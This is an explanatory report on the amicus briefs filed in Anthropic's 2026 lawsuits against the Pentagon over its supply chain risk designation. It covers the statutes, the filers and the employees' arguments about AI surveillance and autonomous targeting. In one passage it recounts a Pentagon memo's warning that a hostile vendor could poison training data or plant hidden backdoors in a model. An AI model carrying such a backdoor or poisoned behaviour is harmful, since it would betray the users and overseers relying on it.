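# Amicus Briefs and Industry Support for Anthropic in Its 2026 Suit Against the Pentagon

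## What was the lawsuit about, and what is an amicus brief?

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic sued the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon. The Pentagon had determined that Anthropic's products posed a supply chain risk to national security. That designation shuts a supplier out of sensitive government technology contracts, and no American company had received it before. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

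Anthropic brought two cases, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. It won the first in August 2026 and lost the second in September, and both still had matters pending before appeals judges that autumn. Many people and organizations filed amicus briefs, nearly all supporting Anthropic. An amicus brief (from *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court") offers the court information or argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The filers, called amici, included Microsoft, trade associations, retired officers, former judges and civil-liberties groups. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity, which the two companies did not sign.

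### The dispute up to 9 March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a family of models for national security users. These models can analyse Top Secret documents and have looser usage rules than the public version. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounted this history in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

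The looser rules kept two prohibitions, often called Anthropic's red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for autonomous killing and did not think it reliable enough. It also worried that AI used for surveillance could make mistakes and amplify them, and that Congress wrote the existing laws before anyone could analyse data at this speed and scale. Both restrictions were terms of use that Anthropic could not technically enforce on classified systems. Its head of public-sector business swore that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model running there, and the Pentagon did not dispute this.

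In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, which would have removed the two restrictions along with the rest of the usage policy. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include similar language in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its policy but kept the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that if this made Anthropic the wrong vendor, he would respect the decision and help with the handover.

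OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials denied the dispute was about surveillance or lethal weapons, and said that private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the Pentagon objected to a supplier holding a veto. Michael later gave the court an example, declaring that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

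Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. He also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, as a way to get Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic later called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

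The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited a statute. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

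Hegseth then signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on the evening of 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each citing a different statute. A memorandum by Michael supplied much of the reasoning. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that would constrain the military more than the law does, had questioned a military use of its technology, and had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that a hostile vendor could poison training data or leave hidden backdoors. Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March.

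Both suits challenge what the government did beyond dropping Claude. Neither asks a court to make the Pentagon buy it. Everyone, including Anthropic, agrees that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and find another vendor, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed at the outset.

### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

The two letters are based on laws that have similar wording but different scope. Section 3252, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, is a defence procurement statute whose original version dates from 2011. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the larger *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act* (2019 compilation).

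| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | A risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or subvert it in some other way | A risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, extract data from it, or manipulate it in some other way |
| Purpose of the interference | To surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information on it |
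| Names an "adversary"? | Yes, without defining the word | No |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology generally, including cloud services, telecommunications and software |
| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Warning to the company | No advance notice required | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |

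Anthropic argues that the executive branch has elsewhere defined "adversary" as six countries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) and that a San Francisco company with no ties to any of them cannot qualify. That argument doesn't apply in the same form to Section 4713, because "any person" on its face includes an American company. Both definitions still require a risk that someone will sabotage or tamper with the product in order to spy on, block or disrupt its use, so being a disagreeable supplier is not enough. Both statutes also require the official to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones the agency considered.

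### What the government barred, and to whom

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three measures the government took against Anthropic: the supply chain designation, an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

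Under a designation, procurement officials may exclude the company as a source and tell a prime contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. Section 3252 allows this only for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons, and for the components that go into them. Lin found nothing in that statute that would let Hegseth bar Anthropic from other agencies or make every Pentagon contractor drop the company. Section 4713 covers far more of what the Pentagon buys, because it includes ordinary information technology. But both statutes concern the government's purchasing, and neither gives the Secretary a general power over what private firms buy from each other.

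Hegseth's post went much further than this, and at a hearing on 24 March the government's lawyer backed away from it, telling Lin that the sentence about commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The lawyer said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the Section 3252 designation, they could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a general licence to write software for a national security system. But the government would not agree to an order blocking the sentence. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had also told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into all contracts with the defence industry. Companies deciding in early March whether to keep Claude knew about the post and the designation, but the government had not yet made its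 concessions.

### Why there were two suits

Anthropic had little choice about where to file. Under Title 41 of the U.S. Code, a company challenging an action under Section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice, and no other court may hear the claim. Section 3252 has no such clause, so a challenge to an action under it starts before a trial judge, like most suits against a federal agency.

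Anthropic filed two cases on the same day. In the broader one, in California, it sued 18 federal bodies and the officials who run them, challenging Trump's order and Hegseth's post as well as the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic made five claims: that the designation violated Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions; that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment; that the President had no authority to impose a government-wide ban; that the company had received no due process; and that the agencies had imposed a penalty Congress never authorised. The D.C. Circuit case has two respondents, the Pentagon and Hegseth, and concerns only the Section 4713 designation. The judges summarised that designation as Hegseth's finding that buying AI from Anthropic creates a supply chain risk, in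 a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Because of the split, Anthropic can win one case and remain designated under the other statute. When Lin ruled for the company in March, Michael replied within hours that the designation was still "in full force and effect", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Outsiders who wanted to support Anthropic in both cases had to file in both courts.

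### How an amicus brief works

Anyone may offer an amicus brief, including companies, charities, professors and groups of employees. In the federal appeals courts, Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs these briefs. The federal government and the states may file without consent or permission. Everyone else needs either the consent of all parties or the court's permission, known as leave. A request for leave must explain the filer's interest and why the brief would be useful and relevant.

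The D.C. Circuit docket shows amici entering both by consent and by leave of the court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case record in a University of Michigan database, lists the OpenAI and Google employees as entering by consent on 12 March and filing the next day. ACLU (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's filing with the Center for Democracy & Technology, is instead a short motion for leave with the proposed brief attached. The court's clerk "lodged" such briefs, holding them without formally accepting them, until the judges granted eight motions at once on 8 April. The judges can also refuse leave, as they did on 20 April to James Lakner, an individual who had submitted a one-page brief. By then consent had become the easier route. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, or TPAF (2026), certified in its April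 brief that both sides had agreed to amicus filings. It also had to certify that a separate brief was necessary, because the D.C. Circuit expects amici on the same side to file jointly where they can.

District courts are less formal. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure contain no general rule on amicus briefs, and trial judges have wide discretion to accept or refuse them. In the California case, the first request for leave to file again came from the OpenAI and Google employees and reached Lin on the day of the complaint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

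Rule 29 also requires disclosures that help show whether a party is behind an amicus brief. A private filer must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it, and whether anyone else outside the amicus, its members and its lawyers did. Corporate filers also disclose their ownership, as TechNet (2026), a brief from technology trade associations, does. These disclosures can reveal ghostwriting and direct funding, but they are much less effective at revealing commercial ties, such as being a party's customer, investor or supplier. Readers have to look for those ties in the filer's description of its own interest or outside the brief.

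A judge may read an amicus brief closely, borrow a phrase from it, or ignore it, since no rule requires a response. Factual statements in the brief are not evidence in the way a sworn declaration is. An amicus cannot add claims to the case or appeal the result, and appeals courts usually decline to consider arguments that only an amicus has raised.

### The test the first briefs had to address

Anthropic asked Lin for a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action for a short time, and for a preliminary injunction, which blocks it until the court decides the case. Lin chose to go straight to the second, so that the government had time to respond. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the company had to establish four things:

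1. It is likely to succeed on the merits of its claims.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favour.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the opponent, the last two merge, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

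Amici are most useful on that merged question. Anthropic can testify to its own losses, but it is badly placed to say whether other contractors are confused or researchers elsewhere have gone quiet, and those effects count as harm to the public. Amici can also help the judge assess likely success, which depends largely on law. A former procurement official or a scholar can explain how the government has used a statute, or why a security rationale looks odd to people who have worked with such rationales. Amici have least to add on irreparable harm, where the judge relies on the company's own evidence, such as its executives' accounts of deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalling within days. The First Amendment claim also makes irreparable harm easier to show, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

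In Washington, Anthropic's emergency motion of 11 March to suspend the designation during the judges' review raised much the same four considerations, but the petition itself did not. Congress listed five grounds on which the D.C. Circuit must strike down a Section 4713 action: that it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, insufficiently supported by the record, or procedurally defective. The public interest is not among them, so a brief about damage to the wider industry had to connect that damage to one of the five.

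## Who filed briefs, when, and on which side?

At least nineteen groups filed amicus briefs in the two cases between March and October 2026. Seventeen supported Anthropic, one supported the government, and one supported neither side. Most filed more than once, for a total of about fifty briefs.

These figures count everyone behind a single brief as one group, even if a few names changed between versions. They leave out corrected copies and two would-be amici whom the D.C. Circuit turned away. Counting names gives a much larger number. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists 44 people, organizations and groups behind twelve briefs, counting 149 former judges as one entry.

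The table shows the day of the month each group first offered its brief at each stage. The March and April dates come from the two court dockets, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces. A dash means no known filing.

| Filer | Type | Side | California, injunction (March) | D.C. Circuit, emergency motion (March) | D.C. Circuit, main petition (April) | California, summary judgment (June) | D.C. Circuit, rehearing (October) |
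|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google employees, in a personal capacity | AI workers | Anthropic | 9 | 13 | 22 | by 12 | – |
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress, First Amendment Lawyers Association | Mostly free-speech and civil-liberties groups | Anthropic | 9 | 12 | 22 | 17 | – |
| Microsoft | Company | Anthropic | 10 | – | – | – | – |
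| Former service secretaries and retired senior officers | Former military leaders | Anthropic | 10 | 12 | 22 | – | – |
| Alan Rozenshtein | Law professor | Anthropic | 11 | 13 | 22 | – | – |
| TechNet and three other technology associations | Trade associations | Anthropic | 13 | 16 | 22 | 16 | – |
| ACT, The App Association | Trade association | Anthropic | 13 | 17 | 22 | about 11 | – |
| Former senior national security officials | Former officials | Anthropic | 13 | 16 | 22 | – | Yes |
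| Catholic moral theologians and ethicists | Scholars | Anthropic | 13 | 16 | 22 | – | Yes |
| Freedom Economy Business Association and others | Business group and investors | Anthropic | 13 | 13 | 22 | – | – |
| American Federation of Government Employees | Union | Anthropic | 13 | – | – | – | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation and others | Think tanks, firms and commentators | Anthropic | – | 12 | 22 | – | – |
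| ACLU and Center for Democracy & Technology | Civil-liberties groups | Anthropic | – | 16 | 22 | by 25 | – |
| 149 former judges and Democracy Defenders Fund | Former judges and a legal advocacy group | Anthropic | – | 17 | 22 | 26 | – |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation | Taxpayer watchdog | Anthropic | – | – | 22 | 16 | – |
| Leon Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology | Former CIA director and a think tank | Anthropic | – | – | 22 | – | Yes (Panetta) |
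| Faith Family Technology Network | Advocacy network | Anthropic | – | – | 22 | – | – |
| Joel Thayer, America First Policy Institute | Think tank | Government | – | – | 23 | – | – |
| Abolitionist Law Center and others | Human rights and technology justice groups | Neither | 13 | – | – | 24 | – |

### The first week in California

On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, the OpenAI and Google employees and the coalition led by FIRE asked to file amicus briefs. Microsoft and the former military leaders followed on 10 March, and Rozenshtein, who teaches law in Minnesota, on 11 March.

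On 12 March, Lin (2026) granted all five requests in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* and allowed anyone else to file without asking. Briefs supporting the injunction were due by 5 p.m. the next day, and briefs opposing it by 5 p.m. on 17 March. Lin also told the parties to use the briefs they were already writing to answer any amicus arguments. The government's opposition was due on 17 March and Anthropic's reply on 20 March, so each side could respond to the other's supporters before the hearing on 24 March.

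Seven more groups filed on 13 March. Five of them asked for permission anyway, and Lin accepted them all the same day. The docket attributes one of those requests to Anthropic, apparently in error. The lawyer who filed it, Stacey Leyton, was representing the American Federation of Government Employees, and Lin treated the request as moot once she had accepted the union's brief.

*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes one group as nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees and another as nearly two dozen former military leaders. Its list of nine filers leaves out the technology trade associations, the former national security officials and the investors, all of whom are on the docket.

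### Washington in March and April

Nine of the California groups also filed in the D.C. Circuit by 17 March, supporting Anthropic's emergency motion to suspend the designation. Three groups that had not filed in California joined them.

The first amicus request came from a group of think tanks, firms and individuals led by the Foundation for American Innovation, including the Institute for Progress, the newsletter ChinaTalk and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The group evidently had its brief ready, since the request reached the court at 12:38 a.m. on 12 March, 83 minutes after Anthropic's motion, and the think tank's announcement, Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), is dated 11 March.

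The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed on 16 March, and the former judges filed a day later. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that prepared the judges' brief, described them as former federal and state judges. Gregg Costa, the partner who led the work, is a former federal trial and appeals judge.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and set a fast schedule for deciding the petition. Amici for Anthropic had until 22 April to file, and amici for the government had until 6 May. All twelve groups from March filed again on 22 April, along with three new ones: the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology, and the Faith Family Technology Network.

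Some of the returning groups had changed. The Foundation for American Innovation's list grew from 12 names to 15. The investors' brief gained Adasina Social Capital and the American Federation of Teachers. The April entries list the former military leaders only as "Former Service Secretaries", without the retired officers.

Announcements from organizations can make the list of briefs look longer than it was. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) reported that several of its charter members, including its board president, Alan Raul, had joined a brief. The docket has no brief under the society's name, so the members must have signed one of the fifteen that other groups filed.

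The judges accepted no briefs from late filers. They turned away James Lakner in April and refused a 12-page brief from the Human Flag Association on 8 June. The association's brief had arrived about two weeks after oral argument, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket does not list which side it supported.

### The later rounds in June and October

On 10 June Anthropic asked Lin for summary judgment, a final decision on the written record without a trial. That prompted another round of briefs in California, mostly from groups that had already filed there or in Washington.

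The app developers' association was among the first to file, under its new name, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026). Briseño (2026) reported on 12 June, in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*, that the OpenAI and Google employees had filed again. In August, Lin's final order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the number of signatories at 38.

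The Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed on 16 June. The taxpayers' group, which had not taken part in the first California round, filed the same day, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). The free-speech coalition, with the same five members as in March, filed Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) a day later. The ACLU and the former judges had previously filed only in Washington. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reported the ACLU's brief on 25 June, and the judges' brief is dated 26 June.

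The June list is probably incomplete. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary says that former federal officials and private companies also filed at this stage, but does not name them. Matthew Klapper, the lawyer who filed Panetta's brief in Washington, is also listed among the lawyers in the California case, which suggests that Panetta filed there too.

After losing before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, Anthropic asked on 13 October for an en banc rehearing, by all the court's active judges. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians as supporters of that request. All had filed briefs in April.

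### Who kept coming back

Six groups filed at four of the five stages, and no group is known to have filed at all five. The OpenAI and Google employees, the free-speech coalition, the technology trade associations and the app developers' association filed in both California rounds and both earlier Washington rounds. The Catholic scholars and the former national security officials are not known to have filed in June, but they filed again in October.

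Microsoft, the government employees' union, the Faith Family Technology Network and the America First Policy Institute each have only one known brief. Microsoft is the only large technology company known to have filed under its own name. It did not file in the D.C. Circuit in March or April, but the trade associations did. In California, the same team from the firm Crowell & Moring represented Microsoft and the trade associations, and one lawyer, Warrington Parker, filed briefs for both on 13 March. They filed separately, but the shared team suggests some coordination, so the seventeen groups' decisions to support Anthropic were probably not all wholly independent.

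### The one brief for the government

Anthropic said in its main D.C. Circuit brief, filed on the evening of 22 April, that no amici had appeared for the government. The next afternoon, Joel Thayer filed a 3,157-word brief supporting the government. Thayer is a lawyer and senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration.

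The docket lists Thayer as both the amicus and the lawyer, but AFPI presents the brief as its own. O'Neill (2026) announced it the same day in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, saying that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government. Other supporters of the government still had almost two weeks to file, but none did. Thayer (2026) later described AFPI's brief in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* as the only amicus brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

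No known brief in the California case supports the government. The docket shows none up to 16 March, the day before the deadline for opponents of the injunction to file, and Lima-Strong and Hendrix list none in their article of 23 March. None of the identified briefs from June supports the government either. Thayer's statement of 28 August criticises Lin's final ruling, but the only brief it mentions is the one the institute filed in Washington.

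The D.C. Circuit's list of lawyers also includes Marc Rotenberg, a longtime privacy advocate who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket does not connect him to any client or brief, so he can't be assigned to a side. The lawyer list isn't a reliable guide to who represented whom, since it also includes Lakner and the Human Flag Association, the two would-be amici the court refused.

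### The brief for neither side

On 13 March the Abolitionist Law Center asked to file a brief "in Favor of Neither Party", and Lin accepted it that day. Lima-Strong and Hendrix say that Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Tech Justice Law Project were also behind it. These groups objected to the military's use of Claude itself, and so to the conduct of both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

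Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that the coalition filed again on 24 June with a fifth member, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO). The coalition did not file in the D.C. Circuit in March or April, so every amicus there in those months took a side.

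## What did the OpenAI and Google employees tell the court?

The OpenAI and Google employees argued that the Pentagon had misused a security power to punish Anthropic, and that this would damage American AI research well beyond one company. As people who work on similar systems, they also defended Anthropic's two restrictions, arguing that AI should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans and that current models are too unreliable to choose whom to kill. They said no law deals adequately with either use, so the limits that developers set are a vital safeguard.

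### Who signed, and who organised the brief

Thirty-seven people signed the first version, on 9 March. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* quotes their description of themselves as "engineers, researchers, scientists, and other professionals". Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Google & OpenAI employees*, a summary written by ChatGPT, names 19 people from OpenAI and 18 from Google, most of them at its research lab, Google DeepMind. Chatbots can garble legal documents, so the details below that rest on this summary are less certain than the passages quoted by reporters and by the employees' lawyers.

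Most of the signatories were researchers or engineers, but a few worked in product, sales or community roles. None of the listed job titles mentions military work. The group could speak with authority about how AI models behave and fail, but less so about how armed forces select targets.

The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alexander Turner, a research scientist who later left Google over its own Pentagon deal, says he signed the brief first, recruited some colleagues and then approached Dean with encouragement from one of the organisers.

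Those organisers came from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit whose AI for Democracy Action Lab represented the employees. Three of its lawyers, Nicole Schneidman, Deana El-Mallawany and Ori Lev, appeared in the California case. They filed the brief within hours of Anthropic's complaint, so they must have prepared it beforehand. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes a campaign "in court and in Congress" that included a letter urging Congress to investigate. The organisation also signed the letter itself, alongside more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders, including Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, another amicus.

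All the employees signed in a personal capacity and named their employers only to show where their perspective came from, but Gizmodo credited the brief to the companies themselves in its headline. In a *New York Times* report of 18 March that Turner reproduces, a former official said that the signatures had added to existing doubts in the government about relying on Google. Fortune (2026) called the brief an unusual show of solidarity between employees of rival companies and said it followed an earlier open letter.

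### Why not just cancel the contract?

The employees objected mainly to the Pentagon's methods. They called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). They argued that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have cancelled the contract and gone to another AI company. Instead, Lima-Strong and Hendrix quote them as saying, it acted "recklessly" to "punish" Anthropic.

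The employees concluded that the purpose of the designation was to harm Anthropic. A buyer who can't get the terms it wants normally walks away, and doing so would have freed the Pentagon from both restrictions. The designation did nothing more to free it from them, but Anthropic's other customers now had to wonder whether they could keep using Claude.

This fits some of the facts well. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon showed that another supplier was available. Cancelling a contract is also one of the less intrusive measures that both statutes require officials to rule out first.

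But the Pentagon had also cited the risk of sabotage by a hostile vendor. If officials sincerely feared that, cancelling their own contract would not have been enough, because Claude could still have reached military systems through other contractors. The employees had not taken part in the negotiations and could not testify about what officials believed. They could show that punishment was a plausible explanation, but proof of unlawful retaliation had to come from the officials' words and records.

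### Would the designation hurt American AI research?

The employees predicted that punishing a leading American AI company would have consequences for the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness", according to Zeff's WIRED article *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (2026). Part of the reason was uncertainty, because if a contract dispute can end in a blacklisting, every AI company that deals with the government has to plan for one.

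They also argued that the designation would "chill open deliberation in our field about the risks and benefits" of AI. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As adds that they mentioned the flow of ideas between competitors. When one lab publishes a weakness in its models, other labs can look for the same weakness in theirs. If a lab expects trouble with the government for admitting that its model is unfit for some task, it has a reason not to disclose it, and everyone else learns less.

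The argument gained some credibility because it came from employees of Anthropic's rivals, which stood to win the business Anthropic lost. But the signatories also had a stake in the outcome, since the Pentagon could use the same threat against their employers. Turner made this point to Google's lawyers in March, warning that if the designation stood, the government could threaten Google with one in every future negotiation.

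Evidence of an actual chill is harder to find. Thirty-seven people signed the brief on the day Anthropic sued, so the designation had not silenced them. Turner asked many senior people to take a stand over several months and reports that nearly all declined. But those requests began before the designation, and people stay silent for many reasons, so the refusals can't show that the Pentagon caused the silence. The damage to competitiveness was also a forecast, which would take years to test. That forecast was still relevant in California, where Lin had to consider the public interest before granting an injunction.

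### How AI could turn scattered data into mass surveillance

The employees objected to mass surveillance because AI might be too effective at it. Their objection to autonomous killing requires a different kind of evidence, because their concern there was that AI would perform too poorly.

According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the employees began their argument about surveillance with information that already exists: camera footage, location records, financial transactions, social connections and the files of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Each source gives only a partial picture on its own, and combining them takes a lot of work. Suppose an agency buys a phone's location history without the owner's name. An analyst can see where the phone is each night, look up who lives there, and search for that person's purchases, contacts and posts. An agency can do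 this for a few suspects, but it would never have enough analysts to do it for a whole country.

AI removes much of that limit. A model can match records, read messages and summarise a person's movements at low cost, and an agency can run many copies at once on data it already has. The employees warned that the result would be a single tool for watching the whole population in real time.

They argued that such a tool does harm even if nobody abuses it. The summary calls this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. People who know that the government could reconstruct their lives may avoid a protest, a meeting or a frank message. If so, a promise to use the tool responsibly would not prevent the harm, because people are reacting to the capability. The effect depends on public awareness,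 so a secret programme might change behaviour less, but the public would also have no chance to object to it.

There is good evidence that US intelligence agencies obtain data about Americans. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes three ways they do this: monitoring social media, buying location data from brokers, and intercepting communications through telephone and internet companies. He identifies the increased capacity AI brings as a major problem for this system, along with legal interpretations that are mostly classified.

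Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains why the wording of a ban matters. Programmes aimed at foreigners also collect huge quantities of Americans' communications without a warrant. The government does not consider this "mass domestic surveillance", because Americans are not the targets. The Pentagon's spokesman could therefore truthfully deny any interest in mass surveillance of Americans even if the Department held a great deal of their data for AI to analyse. This supports the employees' worry about the capability, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way.

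The employees' phrase "domestic mass surveillance" also covers a wide range of practices. The difficult cases fall between an AI model searching one suspect's phone under a warrant, which hardly anyone would oppose, and a file on every resident, which few would defend. Turner later drafted more precise contract terms for Google. They would have barred the use of AI to turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not "already specific, identified subjects of investigation", but allowed targeted analysis of identified people and research on aggregate data. The draft applied to people of every nationality, whereas Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans.

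### Why the employees did not trust AI to choose targets

The employees' main technical claim, as quoted by Protect Democracy, was that the best AI systems then available "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They meant targeting in which a system selects and attacks a target without a human approving the decision.

Pascal's Chatbot Q&As gives several reasons for this. AI models learn from examples and can perform worse when conditions differ from those examples. War constantly creates such differences, including damaged buildings, unfamiliar equipment and deliberate deception by the enemy, and a model may not detect them. Language models also "hallucinate", meaning they produce false information that sounds as confident as true information, so an operator can't judge whether an answer is right by how confident it sounds.

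The employees added that current models cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. The distinction often depends more on context than appearance, so recognising a rifle in an image is not enough to determine whether the person holding it is a lawful target. An armed man may be guarding his shop, and a soldier may be trying to surrender.

These errors are harder to manage because the internal reasoning of AI models is opaque even to their developers. A commander can't easily check why a system chose a target, and investigators may not be able to find out afterwards. A programmer can correct a model's faulty code, and a lawyer can strike a false citation from a draft, but a fully autonomous weapon may leave no time for anyone to step in, and nobody can undo a killing. The employees also warned that when a machine makes the decision, it becomes unclear which person should answer for a mistake.

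The employees' case against fully autonomous weapons is partly about the limits of AI in 2026 and partly about letting AI make lethal decisions at all. Better training and testing might reduce fabrication, errors in new conditions, and confusion between soldiers and civilians, and the employees allowed for such progress by referring to "currently available" systems. But greater accuracy would not make lethal mistakes reversible or settle who is responsible for them.

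Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that weapons in the war in Ukraine can spot and pursue targets on their own, but that none is fully autonomous yet. With the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone, a human selects the target and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack. The employees wanted to protect that human step. Some weapons need a human because of hardware limits, but others involve one only because of a software choice that a developer could change.

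Other critics thought that human approval was too weak a safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that attention to human oversight and company red lines distracts from a more basic problem, which is that generative AI is too inaccurate for any kind of targeting, even when it only advises a human decision-maker. Her figure of accuracy "often at a rate of 50%" is hard to apply here, because accuracy varies so much with the model and the task. But her objection to advisory systems is a serious problem for the employees' position, because an officer who has seconds to review a recommendation may simply approve it without catching the model's errors. Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported that the groups that supported neither side also argued that Claude did not leave humans enough time to judge whether the targets it selected were lawful.

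### Who should set the limits?

According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the employees argued that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules on using AI for large-scale domestic surveillance and no enforceable legal standard for fully autonomous targeting. Until such rules exist, they argued, the contractual and technical limits set by developers are "vital safeguards".

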